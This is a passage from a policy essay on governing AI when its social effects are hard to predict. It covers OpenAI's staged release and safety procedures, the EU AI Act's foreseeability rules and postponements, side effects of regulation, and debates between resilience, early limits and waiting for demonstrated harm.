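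The company could have predicted this by counting complaints per user. That works as long as people with the chatbot behave the same way no matter how many others have it, but they may not. An office that receives 3,000 complaints might start ignoring any that look machine-written, and tenants would then have to find another way to get its attention.

Researchers can measure some of these effects by varying the share of people who take part. In a French trial of job-search help for young graduates, published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 235 local areas to offer the help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible jobseekers. Those who got the help were more likely to find stable work at first, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. A trial that only compared the two groups within one area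 would have exaggerated the benefit. AI companies could vary the share of users from town to town in the same way, though this would not reveal a change in the national supply of teachers.

Control groups may also disappear. METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI, and pupils at schools that must wait five years for the tutor may already use something similar at home.

### What one company checks

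OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a staged procedure for its most capable models. Researchers first train and test a model without live internet access. Employees then use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and company systems, and finally OpenAI releases it to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

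According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, and later relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI draws on employees' experience with the model when deciding whether to release it. After release, investigators search for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that checking a single conversation would miss.

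This is a serious attempt to learn in stages, but it measures almost nothing beyond what a model does or what a malicious user does with it. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but stopping a model can't bring back teachers who have left the profession. OpenAI's employees are also an unusual sample, and while they can discover that a model leaks files, they can't discover what happens when most of a country's fifteen-year-olds do their homework with it.

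OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also leaves out slow effects. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the document in which OpenAI explains how it complies with European and Californian rules. That document defines systemic risk as a model foreseeably causing more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A gradual decline in pupils' ability to work alone would not meet this definition.

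OpenAI admits that its methods are immature even for the dangers it does cover. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators write *safety cases*, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats these as still a goal, because new and complex behaviour keeps emerging as models become more capable. The company also largely judges its own work, though its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring.

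### What counts as foreseeable

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on foresight in two places. Makers of *high-risk* systems, a category that includes some software for schools, hiring and policing, must look for known or reasonably foreseeable risks. The Act also makes foreseeability part of how it defines systemic risk from general-purpose models, a definition that Kolt and colleagues find too narrow.

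The more precisely a company has to foresee a harm, the more the definition leaves out. The maker of a letter-writing chatbot can't say which public office it will overwhelm, or when, but can easily foresee that some offices will receive far more letters. The definition covers a good deal if regulators and courts accept that kind of general prediction, but very little if they require the company to foresee a particular chain of events.

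The test also gets stricter as people learn more. Once one school system has published evidence that a tutor weakens pupils' exam results, later vendors can hardly call the effect unforeseeable. The Act supports this learning by requiring makers of high-risk systems to collect data after sale and use it to reassess the risks. But each company collects data about its own product, so a harm that arises from twenty products together may not appear in any company's data.

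European lawmakers have revised the AI Act several times. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations and expanded them after ChatGPT appeared. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as machinery will start in August 2028 instead of August 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

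The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is a sensible reason for delay, but the delay wasn't adaptive governance in the full sense, because the duties had never applied and so nobody could have observed their effects. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and in that case lawmakers were responding to harm people had already suffered.

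Postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems creates its own Collingridge problem, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when those duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A later start therefore probably leaves more systems outside the rules. Companies that prepared early also got less for their money than those that waited, so firms may be more likely to wait next time.

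### Rules have side effects too

If society's response to a new technology is hard to predict, so is its response to a new law. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that when a government sorts AI systems by risk, companies may split a product into parts that each fall below the threshold, move risky functions to another country, or pass the risk on to their customers. These responses reduce harm where regulators are looking but increase it elsewhere. The paper argues mostly from theory, but there is evidence of similar behaviour in other areas. Many French labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that unusually many firms stop at 49.

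Rules can also prevent useful things. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps would have been useful, though presumably not all. *Both eyes open* (2023) finds, in a theoretical model of competing AI developers, that regulators who deter unsafe behaviour also tend to slow companies down when the risk is low. Early on, regulators can't easily tell whether the risk is high or low.

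The objection is right that anyone who counts unpredictability against deployment must also count it against regulation. But it doesn't show that governments should leave AI alone, since inaction has risks too, as Sunstein pointed out. Officials can ask the same questions about a rule as about a product: whether they could undo it, how they would notice it failing, and how many people a mistake would affect. A reporting requirement is easier to undo than the publication of model weights, which nobody can recall. Still, repealing a rule is often hard, because companies that have paid to comply may want to keep a rule that deters new rivals.

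*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends treating policies as hypotheses, testing them first in simulations and revising them afterwards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends that governments set safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. It mentions only strengthening rules, but a government that learns from experience will sometimes find that a rule does nothing, and should then drop it.

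### Resilience, early limits or demonstrated harm

People who accept all of this still disagree about what governments should do first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to focus on reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to withstand a shock, recover from it and adapt. They favour measures that would help in many futures, including incident reporting, legal protection for outside researchers, and help for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI. They also want governments to fund research on risks and monitor how people use AI.

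Resilience is attractive under deep uncertainty because it doesn't require anyone to predict which harm will come. A school system that can teach for a month without its AI tutor is prepared for a cyberattack, a bankrupt vendor and a faulty update. Resilience helps less against a harm that leaves no chance to recover. It also costs money in years when nothing goes wrong, so managers will be tempted to cut it.

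Supporters of early binding limits base their case on those unrecoverable harms. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Collingridge dilemma supports acting early, because governments can stop a system that doesn't exist yet more easily than one that millions of people depend on. OpenAI itself now says it will promote international approaches to determining when development should slow or stop. But the right limit is hard to choose. The computing thresholds show how quickly a measure can go out of date, and Bengio and colleagues warn that firms may relocate to avoid stricter rules.

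Others would wait for demonstrated harm before regulating. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Rules that respond to real cases are easier to target at a specific problem. The ban on fake nude pictures, for example, covers an abuse that legislators could describe precisely.

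In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They add that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to check who is asking for proof, though a self-interested argument can still be correct. Their stronger point is that AI companies hold much of the evidence, so governments that want to act on evidence first need rules that produce it. The paper lists 15 regulatory goals for this purpose.

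Kapoor and Narayanan could agree with much of that list, and so could someone who favors waiting, but not indefinitely. Reporting rules also have side effects, since a company that must disclose every incident it finds has a reason to look less hard. But these rules restrict little, and a government can tighten or drop them later.

All of these people might accept something like the revised pilot of the AI tutor, with some schools left out for comparison and a plan for withdrawing the tutor. They would disagree about a system that might cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from a failed pilot.
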